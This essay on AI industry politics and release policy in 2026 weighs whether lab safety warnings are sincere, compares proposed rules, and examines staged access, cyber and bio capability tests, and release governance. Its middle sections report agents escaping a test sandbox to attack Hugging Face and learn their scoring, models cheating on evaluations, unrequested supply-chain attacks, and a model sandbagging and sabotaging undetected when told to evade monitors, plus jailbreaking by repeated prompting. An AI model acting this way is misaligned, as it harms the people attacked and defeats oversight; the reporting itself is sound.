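Burry's first reason does not answer Amodei's main example. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were existing models, and they did damage whether or not they could truly reason. The point about unavoidable slowdowns is harder to dismiss. According to *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* in Tom's Guide, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026 because the focus on safety made it an "ill-advised moment". The American Conservative suggests that OpenAI's growing losses were part of the reason, which is compatible with Altman's explanation.

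The point about publicity applies better to Anthropic, which did sell shares that autumn. But its warnings began long before it planned the sale. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, before Anthropic existed, and in 2023 he asked the US Senate for a system of testing and auditing. He is therefore unlikely to have invented the danger for investors, though he could still have chosen a convenient time to emphasize it.

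Burry has a financial interest as well, so if that were enough to discredit an argument, it would discredit his too. He said in September that he had bought put options, which gain value when share prices fall, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Says Anthropic’s IPO Filing Changes Nothing*. He also wrote that markets should "tank hard" and so prevent Anthropic and OpenAI from going public.

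Other critics think the companies are sincerely afraid but also have a commercial interest. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the companies have both safety concerns and "some commercial anxiety". She found the timing of the appeals very suspicious because cheap Chinese models were undercutting American ones. Mozilla had estimated that month that open-weight models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute pointed out that the companies have many users but little to stop those users from leaving.

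Von Thun worries that governments will let the companies form "a safety cartel". He would prefer public rules such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. He favors this remedy whether or not the executives are honest, because he thinks they should not be the ones to decide which risks are acceptable.

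*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition: it had just reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Those profits also weaken The American Conservative's suggestion that the companies want to slow down because they are losing money, an explanation that fits OpenAI better than Anthropic.

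### The objection from the left

Truthout argues that the employees' letter and the Open Weights letter, which Microsoft, Nvidia and others had published four days earlier, would have the same result. The public would get AI in every office and school, while the most powerful systems stayed in a few private hands. The Open Weights signatories want institutions everywhere to adopt models that they can download and adapt. The employees want governments to manage the small group of companies at the frontier, which would make those companies indispensable for defining the dangers and writing the rules. Truthout says that both letters take private ownership for granted, but it does not allege a conspiracy.

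This objection would hold even if every warning were sincere. It also applies to the size thresholds that defenders of safety laws rely on, because a rule can exempt every small company and still leave the large ones in charge. Truthout is less clear about how public or worker ownership would make a dangerous model safe, and a publicly owned laboratory would still have to decide whom to trust with it.

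Some politicians on the left want to go further than Amodei. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on AI that exceeds human abilities, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejects a ban because authoritarian states might build such systems first, because a ban would forgo their benefits, and because he believes companies can build them safely. The ban would destroy much of what Anthropic's shareholders have paid for. The warning by itself therefore does not favour the company, and any advantage to Anthropic must come from the remedy it proposes.

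### Whom the rules would bind

Anthropic supported three state bills that require developers to publish safety information: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for stricter federal rules. The table compares that proposal with the California and New York laws.

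| Rule | Who has the full set of duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers above the same two thresholds | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
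| Anthropic's federal proposal | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Publish a safety framework and a risk report at least every six months; report serious incidents within 15 days; hire an independent evaluator |

Neither the small company in the invented example nor a start-up that builds an application on someone else's model would owe any of these duties in full. The spending test in Anthropic's proposal would cover a well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold anything, but a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford to write two risk reports. The fixed-cost version of the capture argument is therefore a weak objection to these rules.

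Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, made a narrower complaint. Freedom Bunker reports his view that if the rules bind only companies with "armies of lawyers", those companies will also write them and then shut others out. His own company would probably be exempt, but one that caught up with the leaders would have to comply. How hard that would be depends on how demanding the rules are. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that they would be too easy, because a company could satisfy a reporting duty on paper. He says that Anthropic already wrote one safety document for SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy. Duties of that kind would not keep many competitors out, though they would also do little for safety.

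The thresholds could also change. Anthropic proposed that officials review them at least once a year and eventually measure capability instead of computing power, since it expects dangerous models to become cheaper to train. Measuring capability makes sense if the purpose is safety, because a model that can design a weapon is just as dangerous when a small company builds it. But if the revenue and spending thresholds also disappeared, small companies would lose their protection just as they became able to compete. Lawmakers who wanted both safety and competition could tie the duties to capability and have the government pay for smaller developers' testing.

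Unlike a fixed cost, the 60-to-90-day wait would mostly delay the leading company while others caught up, because, as Amodei describes it, the wait would apply to a model significantly more capable than existing ones. A company that cared only about keeping its lead would have little reason to ask for that. The proposed capability thresholds could instead protect the leader. If it had already met the safety standard for a given level, a competitor with a better model but weaker safeguards would have to stop.

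### What the companies lobbied for

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could have suspended one. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

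Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft and preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim, writing in the newsletter Transformer, objected that Anthropic's draft made models harder to block and let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed a year earlier, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic replied that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

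The draft is stronger evidence of self-interest than anything in the two essays, but not of the kind Sacks describes. A company trying to burden its competitors with heavy costs would not ask for cheap, self-certified evaluators. The draft would have made things easier for every frontier developer, including Anthropic, and would have removed some of the stricter state rules. Anthropic did have good reason to want a judge involved, because the government had shut off Fable 5 in June with a letter that gave no details, but that does not explain the weak rules for evaluators.

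Amodei's second essay, six weeks later, was tougher. He called for licensed testers and a power to block training as well as release, and said states should be free to go beyond federal law in most areas. Sacks had accused the companies of wanting government approval to replace product liability, but Amodei wrote that obeying AI rules should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused through carelessness. The essay is weaker evidence of Anthropic's intentions than whether its lobbyists now ask for the same things.

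The AI industry also funded opposing political groups. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That group's main opponent, Leading the Future, had started in 2025 with pledges of more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Leading the Future wants a single national framework instead of separate state laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

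OpenAI's president helped to pay for a campaign against the sponsor of a strict AI law, which suggests that such laws don't obviously benefit the biggest companies. Andreessen Horowitz's position is easier to explain, since it invests in start-ups. But Anthropic's donation was also an attempt to elect the people who would write the rules it must follow. The two committees show that AI companies and their investors disagree about which laws would suit them, and that both sides will pay for influence.

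### Telling a sincere warning from a strategic one

A warning can be true even if the company issuing it profits from it, as when a maker of smoke alarms warns about fire. The attack that Amodei cites was on Hugging Face, which makes its money from open models and had no wish to help Anthropic obtain stricter rules. Anyone can study that attack to learn whether AI agents can break into computer systems, and Amodei's shareholdings have no bearing on the answer. They matter more for claims that only Anthropic can check, such as how quickly its unreleased models are improving.

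Motive also matters when a company moves from describing a danger to recommending a law, because it may choose the remedy that suits it best. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) makes this its main complaint, alleging that the outside bodies Amodei wants to rely on are tied to Anthropic by money, friendship and marriage. The proper response to such a conflict is to choose other evaluators or have the government appoint them, since the models may still need evaluation.

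Internal documents would be the best evidence of whether the warnings are sincere. Messages in which executives discussed a warning as a way to hurt competitors, or privately called it nonsense, would strongly support the charge, while evidence that they were more frightened in private than in public would count heavily against it. Nothing made public about Anthropic's warnings is as direct as Ilya Sutskever's 2023 remark that OpenAI kept its models closed because of competition.

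Without such documents, the most informative evidence is what a company does when safety and profit conflict. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Figures for each case, checked by someone outside the company, would make that claim much stronger. Anthropic would also strengthen it by keeping its voluntary limits after a competitor overtook it, or by supporting a rule that cost it more than it cost OpenAI and Google.

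Amodei also wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. If independent tests in September 2027 find nothing close to that ability, his next warning will deserve less weight, even if he believed this one.

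## The case that some models should not go to everyone at once

Whatever the companies' motives, people who defend restricted access usually argue as follows:

1. A developer that publishes a model's weights can never get them back.
2. A few people with a dangerous capability can harm a very large number of others.
3. The people who could protect the public need time to do it.
4. A developer that waits too long can still release the model later, but the damage from releasing it too early may be permanent.

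They conclude that developers should give the most dangerous models to a few users first and gradually admit others, rather than keep the models secret permanently. They leave open who should choose the first users.

### From staged release to structured access

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, hoping to give people time to become more suspicious of what they read. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* sorted potential abusers into three groups: curious or ideologically motivated people with little skill, programmers who could build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. OpenAI admitted that it could hardly observe the well-funded groups. A delay hinders amateurs more than governments, because an amateur has to wait until somebody publishes the model, while a government may be able to build or steal one.

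A staged release of weights still ends with everyone able to have a copy. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed letting people use a model without possessing it. He argued that sharing only part of the knowledge of a technology with both good and harmful uses doesn't work, because people end up knowing either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, which made it unusable until people found substitute code online and could use it without restriction. Structured access avoids this problem because the developer keeps the whole model and decides which functions people may use.

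Anthropic combined the two ideas in 2026 when it gave Mythos Preview to chosen partners first and kept the weights to itself. OpenAI relied more on checking identities. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), OpenAI described expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams responsible for critical software. The paper presents such programmes as a middle way between access for a small closed group, whose results outsiders cannot reproduce, and general release, which may make attacks easier to attempt.

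In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes much the same argument. It says publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and that defenders with access to the best closed models have a limited time to prepare before open models catch up. AISI also acknowledges the benefits of open weights, which some of its own safety research relies on.

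### Weights that nobody can recall

Few people dispute that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Weights can also leak before then. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers before publishing the weights, but Solaiman notes that the weights leaked after 12 days. A staged release therefore needs good security.

Developers might also make an open model safe before publishing it. In October 2026 AISI reported on one method, removing dangerous material from the training data. This worked well on open-weight protein models, but further training might undo it. Teaching a model to refuse is an even weaker safeguard. When the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied.

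Safeguards on hosted models fail too. In February, AISI described an automated technique for getting past the safeguards on even the best-defended models. But a developer can still repair a safeguard on a model it hosts.

Anthropic could have sold access to Mythos Preview through a paid interface without publishing its weights, so the argument about weights does not explain why it refused. Defenders of the refusal have to claim that a customer could do lasting damage before Anthropic noticed. That claim is plausible if the model was as capable as Anthropic reported, because the company said in April that it did not yet have safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers.

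### What the models can do to computer systems

AISI built two simulated networks to test how well AI models can carry out a complete cyberattack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* introduces both. One imitates a company with about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The other requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The table draws on AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and on the update in its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

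| Model | Company network: complete takeovers | Industrial system: complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None; 16 of 32 steps on average | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | None |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT‑5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | None |

These attacks are also fairly cheap. A full-length attempt on the company network cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6. Even at several times that price, a small criminal group could attack far more networks than its members could by hand, which supports the claim that a few people could harm many.

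But the simulated company was an easy target. The models began with access to its network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, and said it did not know whether the model could defeat good defences. The lack of defenders in the simulation should reassure a bank more than a small clinic, which may have nobody watching its network either. In July AISI also reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another reason not to treat the scores as exact.

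Experts disagree about how sudden the improvement was. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 then beat both trends, though AISI was unsure whether progress had permanently sped up. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says the latest models continue a long-term trend, but its main example is a test of general programming rather than hacking. If the Forum is right, companies and governments could have seen the danger coming, so they have less excuse for improvised restrictions.

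Anthropic's evidence came from real software, including the flaws it announced in April. Schneier on Security reports that Mythos Preview also turned weaknesses in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model. Security contractors checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed with its severity rating in 89% of them. The false alarm rate is still missing, which matters because independent researchers have found that similar models can catch nearly every real flaw but also report convincing, imaginary ones in correct code.

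GPT‑5.5 gave critics a better objection because anyone could buy it. In May 2026, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* noted that AISI had found GPT‑5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more guidance from the user. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains part of the disagreement by noting that some testers had compared GPT‑5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one.

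GPT‑5.5's release suggests that a company can sell a model of roughly this ability with the dangerous functions blocked, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. It does not show that Anthropic could safely have sold Mythos without safeguards, because GPT‑5.5 refuses to write attack code for ordinary customers. Developers probably can't avoid the problem by leaving hacking skills out. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks these skills are increasingly a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy, which customers want.

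In September, OpenAI gave GPT‑6 Astra its highest danger rating for cybersecurity, "Critical". The rating is roughly for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI both wrote the definition and applied it, but outside tests also found a large improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests on current software and hardware in which nobody had planted a flaw. Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. Because these were real products, the results answer part of the objection to AISI's simulations. Even so, OpenAI withheld only Astra's strongest cyber functions from the public.

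### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents damaged a real company's security without any criminal directing them. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. METR, which investigated, reported that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

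Breakthrough Journal published a sceptical account by two writers who usually criticise predictions of technological catastrophe. They argue that OpenAI rewarded undetected cheating during training, set the agents impossible tasks, gave them almost unlimited computing power and confined them badly. OpenAI also deliberately switched off safeguards it uses in its commercial products. The writers see little sign that the agents acted of their own volition, and they consider misuse by people a far more obvious danger.

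If they are right, the incident is weak evidence of how Astra or Fable would behave for an ordinary customer. But it is more worrying for open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can also run it without safeguards. Most amateurs would still lack the computing power to run hundreds of agents at once.

Later events make it harder to blame a single badly run test. AISI reported in September that Astra, with its cyber classifiers switched off, carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. Such an attack reaches its targets through software they depend on. AISI also disclosed that agents running on Mythos 5 in one of its own evaluations had acted against real people and organisations without permission. Critics can fairly say that keeping a model among trusted institutions does not make it safe, since one of the most careful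 of them lost control of it. But that is a reason for those institutions to improve their security before anyone else gets the same model without safeguards.

### Biology and the limits of the evidence

A biological attack is the best example of an irreversible harm that one person could inflict on many. However, there is less direct evidence that AI models would help such an attacker. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research and found much of it speculative or limited in its methods.

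The most rigorous test since then is a randomised trial with 153 novices, some of whom could use mid-2025 AI models while the rest had only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed a full series of laboratory tasks, and 5.2% of those with AI models did, compared with 6.6% of the others. That is four people against five if the groups were about equal in size.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, since more than nine in ten failed with or without them. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because the margin of error is roughly seven or eight percentage points either way. The models could have nearly doubled the success rate or lowered it. The trial also didn't test the models of 2026 or people who already had some training. The lack of trained participants matters because Anthropic's concern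 about Mythos 5 was mainly that it could help well-funded groups, not that it could replace experts.

Other studies suggest more danger, though most measure something easier than completing the laboratory work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure as with the internet alone. AISI also said that novices in its internal studies had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI help, which does conflict with the trial's main result. In a separate experiment on computer-based biology problems, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without, and nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

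SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared models with PhD biologists. The models matched or beat the biologists at well-documented technical tasks but had mixed results on tasks that needed creativity. These findings justify caution about giving everyone new models with no biological safeguards. They don't yet show that a novice with a chatbot could cause an epidemic, and they give little support to a block as broad as Fable 5's.

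### How long defenders need

Glasswing's partners seem to have used their early access to find more flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) estimates that firms with access more than doubled their disclosures within six months, relative to Chinese firms. But a restriction also delays defenders without access, perhaps more than it delays a foreign intelligence agency.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem mathematically. Even when a developer withholds a model, others may build, steal or copy a substitute, or wait for another company to publish one. Commey assumes that each group obtains a substitute at a constant rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years and the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate publication makes a difference only to people who would otherwise still be waiting. The table applies Commey's baseline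 rates, which are assumed rather than measured, to one year.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one within a year anyway | What immediate publication adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Ordinary defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers | So long that most never get one | About 0% | About 100 percentage points |

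On these figures, publication helps ordinary defenders more than well-resourced attackers, as critics of restriction argue. But it helps opportunistic attackers most, because they have no other way to get the capability. Whether publication does more good than harm then depends on how much damage opportunistic attackers could do and how much protection each defender adds. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to open weights with few safeguards, and finds that each can be the best under some assumptions.

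The same mathematical model gives the chance that a head start works, meaning that a chosen defender finishes its repairs before attackers obtain a substitute and before the developer publishes the AI model. If a defender finishes at rate μ, attackers obtain a substitute at rate λ and publication comes after τ years, the chance is μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

Suppose attackers need 1.05 years on average and publication comes after six months. A defender that needs three months on average has a 74% chance of finishing in time, while one that needs a year has a 32% chance. Delaying publication by another six months raises these chances to 80% and 44%. The slow defender would gain much more from cutting its average repair time to three months than from the extra six months of secrecy, which supports the Stimson Center's call to pay for faster repairs.

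Attackers may have to wait less time than Commey assumes. AISI found in the summer of 2026 that the best open models had the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. But it warned that open developers might take longer to match the leap made by Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5.

Large software companies also can't repair systems they know little about. The essay on Schneier's blog gives medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software as examples. Mythos is probably worse at finding flaws in these on its own, because it saw less code of this kind in training, but an attacker who knows the equipment could make up for that. The essay recommends giving access to specialists in these fields. That would make the first group of users more useful, though each addition would increase the risk of a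 leak.

### The cost of waiting

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, disputes the idea that a delay is easy to put right. In *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, June 2026), he agrees that advanced AI could cause catastrophes and thinks Anthropic was probably right to launch Fable 5 cautiously. But he points out that companies earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. They also need many real users before they can learn which safeguards block too much and which too little. Above all, Ball fears that restricting the best models to people who are already powerful would be incompatible with a democratic republic.

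A developer can recover from a few months of lost sales, but a hospital may not recover from an attack it could have prevented with a better model. A group that gains power through early access may also be able to keep that power. The ability to withdraw access also creates risks, because a provider or government can cut off a hospital as easily as it can cut off a criminal. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) makes this point about countries, whose cyber defences increasingly depend on access that others can revoke.

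Erring toward delay is clearly safer only when the harm feared from release is much worse than the harm from waiting. A long wait is easier to defend for a model that could help start an epidemic than for one that finds software flaws, because finding flaws also helps people fix them. GPT-2's nine-month delay did little lasting damage, partly because it was temporary.

### Who should choose the first users

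Some people in the safety community think Anthropic had a duty to hold back Mythos Preview but no legitimate authority to decide alone who got access. Even a modest rule, such as giving the model to credible defenders, raises political questions. An American company might prioritize firms that protect American consumers, while someone in another country might prioritize their own government's cyber agency. A company that preferred democracies would have to decide which governments qualify and what to do when an ally stops being democratic.

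In 2022, Shevlane addressed the charge that restricting access to models concentrates power. He argued that publishing a model lets people use it but gives them no say in how others use it, and that it does not always help the weak. Selling handcuffs to everyone, he wrote, does not spread the power to make arrests, because the law gives that power to the police. The comparison works for surveillance software but less well for a model that finds software flaws, since a small firm needs no special authority to repair its own code. Shevlane accepted that developers should not have the only say over access, and suggested that governments or independent bodies set standards for it.

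The most common proposal is to publish the criteria for access. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends classifying tools by risk and stating what makes a user legitimate and how to verify it. Applicants could then see what they have to prove, and outsiders could check whether a company was favouring its customers. Published criteria can still be unfair. Requiring a university post or a large security team, for example, would exclude many competent people, especially in poorer countries.

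An outside body could apply the criteria. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Auditors could then publish embarrassing results without fear of losing access. Shevlane imagined a shared organisation that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who could use which functions. Besides independence from the company, a board would need published standards and the staff to apply them quickly. The US government was an outside body when it limited GPT‑5.6 in June, but Ball complained that nobody, including the officials, knew what a developer had to do to get permission for a general release.

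Applicants the board or company rejects would also need a way to appeal. Anthropic lets rejected applicants for Mythos try again after a week, which helps someone who forgot a document but not someone who thinks the company misjudged them. A useful appeal would go to different people, who could see the evidence and would have to give reasons, leaving out details that would teach criminals how to pass the checks. They could also grant temporary access in an emergency, which Hugging Face could have used in July.

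Finally, an end date would make it harder for a temporary precaution to give some people privileged access permanently. Commey's calculation suggests basing the date on how quickly defenders can make repairs. A fixed date might force a company to release a model before its safeguards worked, so the restriction could expire unless the outside body renewed it and published its reasons. Once people can download an equally capable model, the restriction would mainly hold back those who obey it, so the body should be reluctant to renew it.

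## Do safety staff decide when models are released?

An outside board that allots early access is still a proposal. For now, the company that built a model decides when to release it, unless a government intervenes. People who accuse safety staff of holding up models usually assume that they make the release decision or can at least veto it. OpenAI has published enough about the launch of GPT‑6 Astra, its first model rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, to test that assumption.

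### GPT‑6 Astra from training to launch

OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework in October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). The framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to sell it, and OpenAI is supposed to stop development until it has specified the safeguards.

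The first check on Astra was a "blocking" evaluation, which it had to pass before OpenAI's employees could use it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The evaluation tested alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

OpenAI had already suspected that Astra might be Critical, and spent several weeks gathering evidence. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that it had seen the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than GPT‑5.6 Sol on this test too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate exercise with human experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser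 opened a file.

Those results determined the rating, but to justify a release, OpenAI also had to show that its safeguards worked. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. In other tests, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave the models a nearly impossible task and an opportunity to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving it. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed and marked all these tests itself, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes outside evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, a firm that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models.

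The testers did not decide what to do with the results. The table shows who had which powers under OpenAI's rules.

| Role | Who | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Test | OpenAI's own teams; AISI and Apollo Research | Report what they find |
| Advise | Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's internal safety leaders | Recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards |
| Decide | OpenAI's executives | Accept or reject the recommendation |
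| Oversee | Safety and Security Committee of the board | Review major releases and delay a launch |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* explicitly allows executives to reject the advisory group's recommendations. The group depended on executives more directly under the framework's first version, when the chief executive appointed its members for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

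The board committee is the only body in the table that can stop a launch the executives want. When OpenAI made it independent of management in September 2024, Jay Peters reported for The Verge that it had authority to delay releases over safety concerns. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members OpenAI named were a co-founder of Quora, a retired general and a former Sony lawyer, so the committee is not a group of safety staff. OpenAI says company leadership briefs the committee, which means it learns about a model's tests from the executives whose decision it is supposed to check.

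OpenAI's accounts of its delays in 2026 use "we" throughout and do not identify which of these bodies asked for the delays. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the advisory group ever recommended against a launch and was overruled, or whether the executives would have waited without being asked.

Astra's launch shows that a bad safety result doesn't necessarily stop a release. OpenAI had found the model harder to monitor than GPT‑5.6 Sol. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI disclosed this on launch day and released the model anyway, arguing that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules in the first place. That may have been the right decision, but it suggests that the safety team doesn't block every release that worries it.

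California's SB 53 gives some of these procedures legal force by requiring large developers to follow the safety framework they publish. However, OpenAI uses a separate document for that purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the minimum requirements of such laws. The company says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go further. Executives who ignored one of those practices might break company rules without breaking the law.

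### Government institutes can test a model but not forbid it

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model or to block a release. It tests models because companies agree to let it. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, without giving it new powers. Ministers said then that it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

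AISI's work on Astra shows the limits of those powers. AISI tested the model before launch, but it didn't publish its finding that Astra would sometimes attack software suppliers without being asked until later in September, when customers already had the model. It also tested the successor, GPT‑6.2 Astra. The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists AISI's results under the heading "Misaligned!", and OpenAI released that model as well. The institute can embarrass a company or persuade it to fix something, which may matter a lot, but the company still decides when to release the model.

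Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, defines accountability in three parts. Somebody must be able to see what an organisation does, require it to explain itself before a competent body, and impose consequences if the explanation is not good enough. AISI can see some of what a company does and, if the company cooperates, get some explanation, but it can't impose consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration can do all three for medical devices that use AI, and it can order a recall or withdraw its authorisation. It had authorised more than 1,250 of these devices by early 2025. Rost calls the AI companies' voluntary commitments the mechanism that actually governs the most capable models.

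The American institute also began as an AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented the change as a move away from regulation.

CAISI seems to have been weakest when an official safety body might have mattered most. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, wrote in Hyperdimensional in June 2026 that the administration had hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run the centre, and that senior officials fired this person within days. He added that the remaining staff had "reportedly" been under a stop-work order for much of the period after the Mythos announcement, and could not communicate with other agencies. Ball knows many of the people involved, but he was passing on the stop-work claim from others. Someone at the centre, or documents, would need to confirm it before readers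 could rely on it much.

CAISI, the US government's AI institute, had no formal role when the Commerce Secretary forced Fable 5 off the market that month. The officials who can stop a model therefore work elsewhere in the government, and Ball knew of nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI.

Critics can still argue that safety advocates caused all this by frightening officials, a view Ball attributes to the investor Marc Andreessen and rejects. He points out that only seven months earlier, a leaked draft executive order had called the catastrophic potential of AI a "purely speculative suspicion". An administration won over by years of warnings would hardly have written that. The change in between was Mythos's ability to break into well-protected software. Ball had given some of those warnings himself and so has a reason to defend them, but the sequence of events supports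 his argument.

### Safety researchers who cannot get access

Many of the people accused of controlling access to AI models lack access themselves. People who probe a model for dangerous behaviour often have to break its terms of use, for example by trying to make it produce forbidden answers, and the company may then close their accounts or sue them. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for independent researchers, in which companies would promise not to take legal action against good-faith research and would protect the researchers from losing their accounts. Hundreds of people signed a letter in support.

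By 2026 the problem had grown from closed accounts to include models that outsiders could not use at all. A company can widen the "model access gap" between its employees and outsiders by withholding a model, releasing it months after its staff start using it, or adding safeguards that do not apply to its staff. Price, usage limits and the ability to retrain a model for a particular task also affect the gap.

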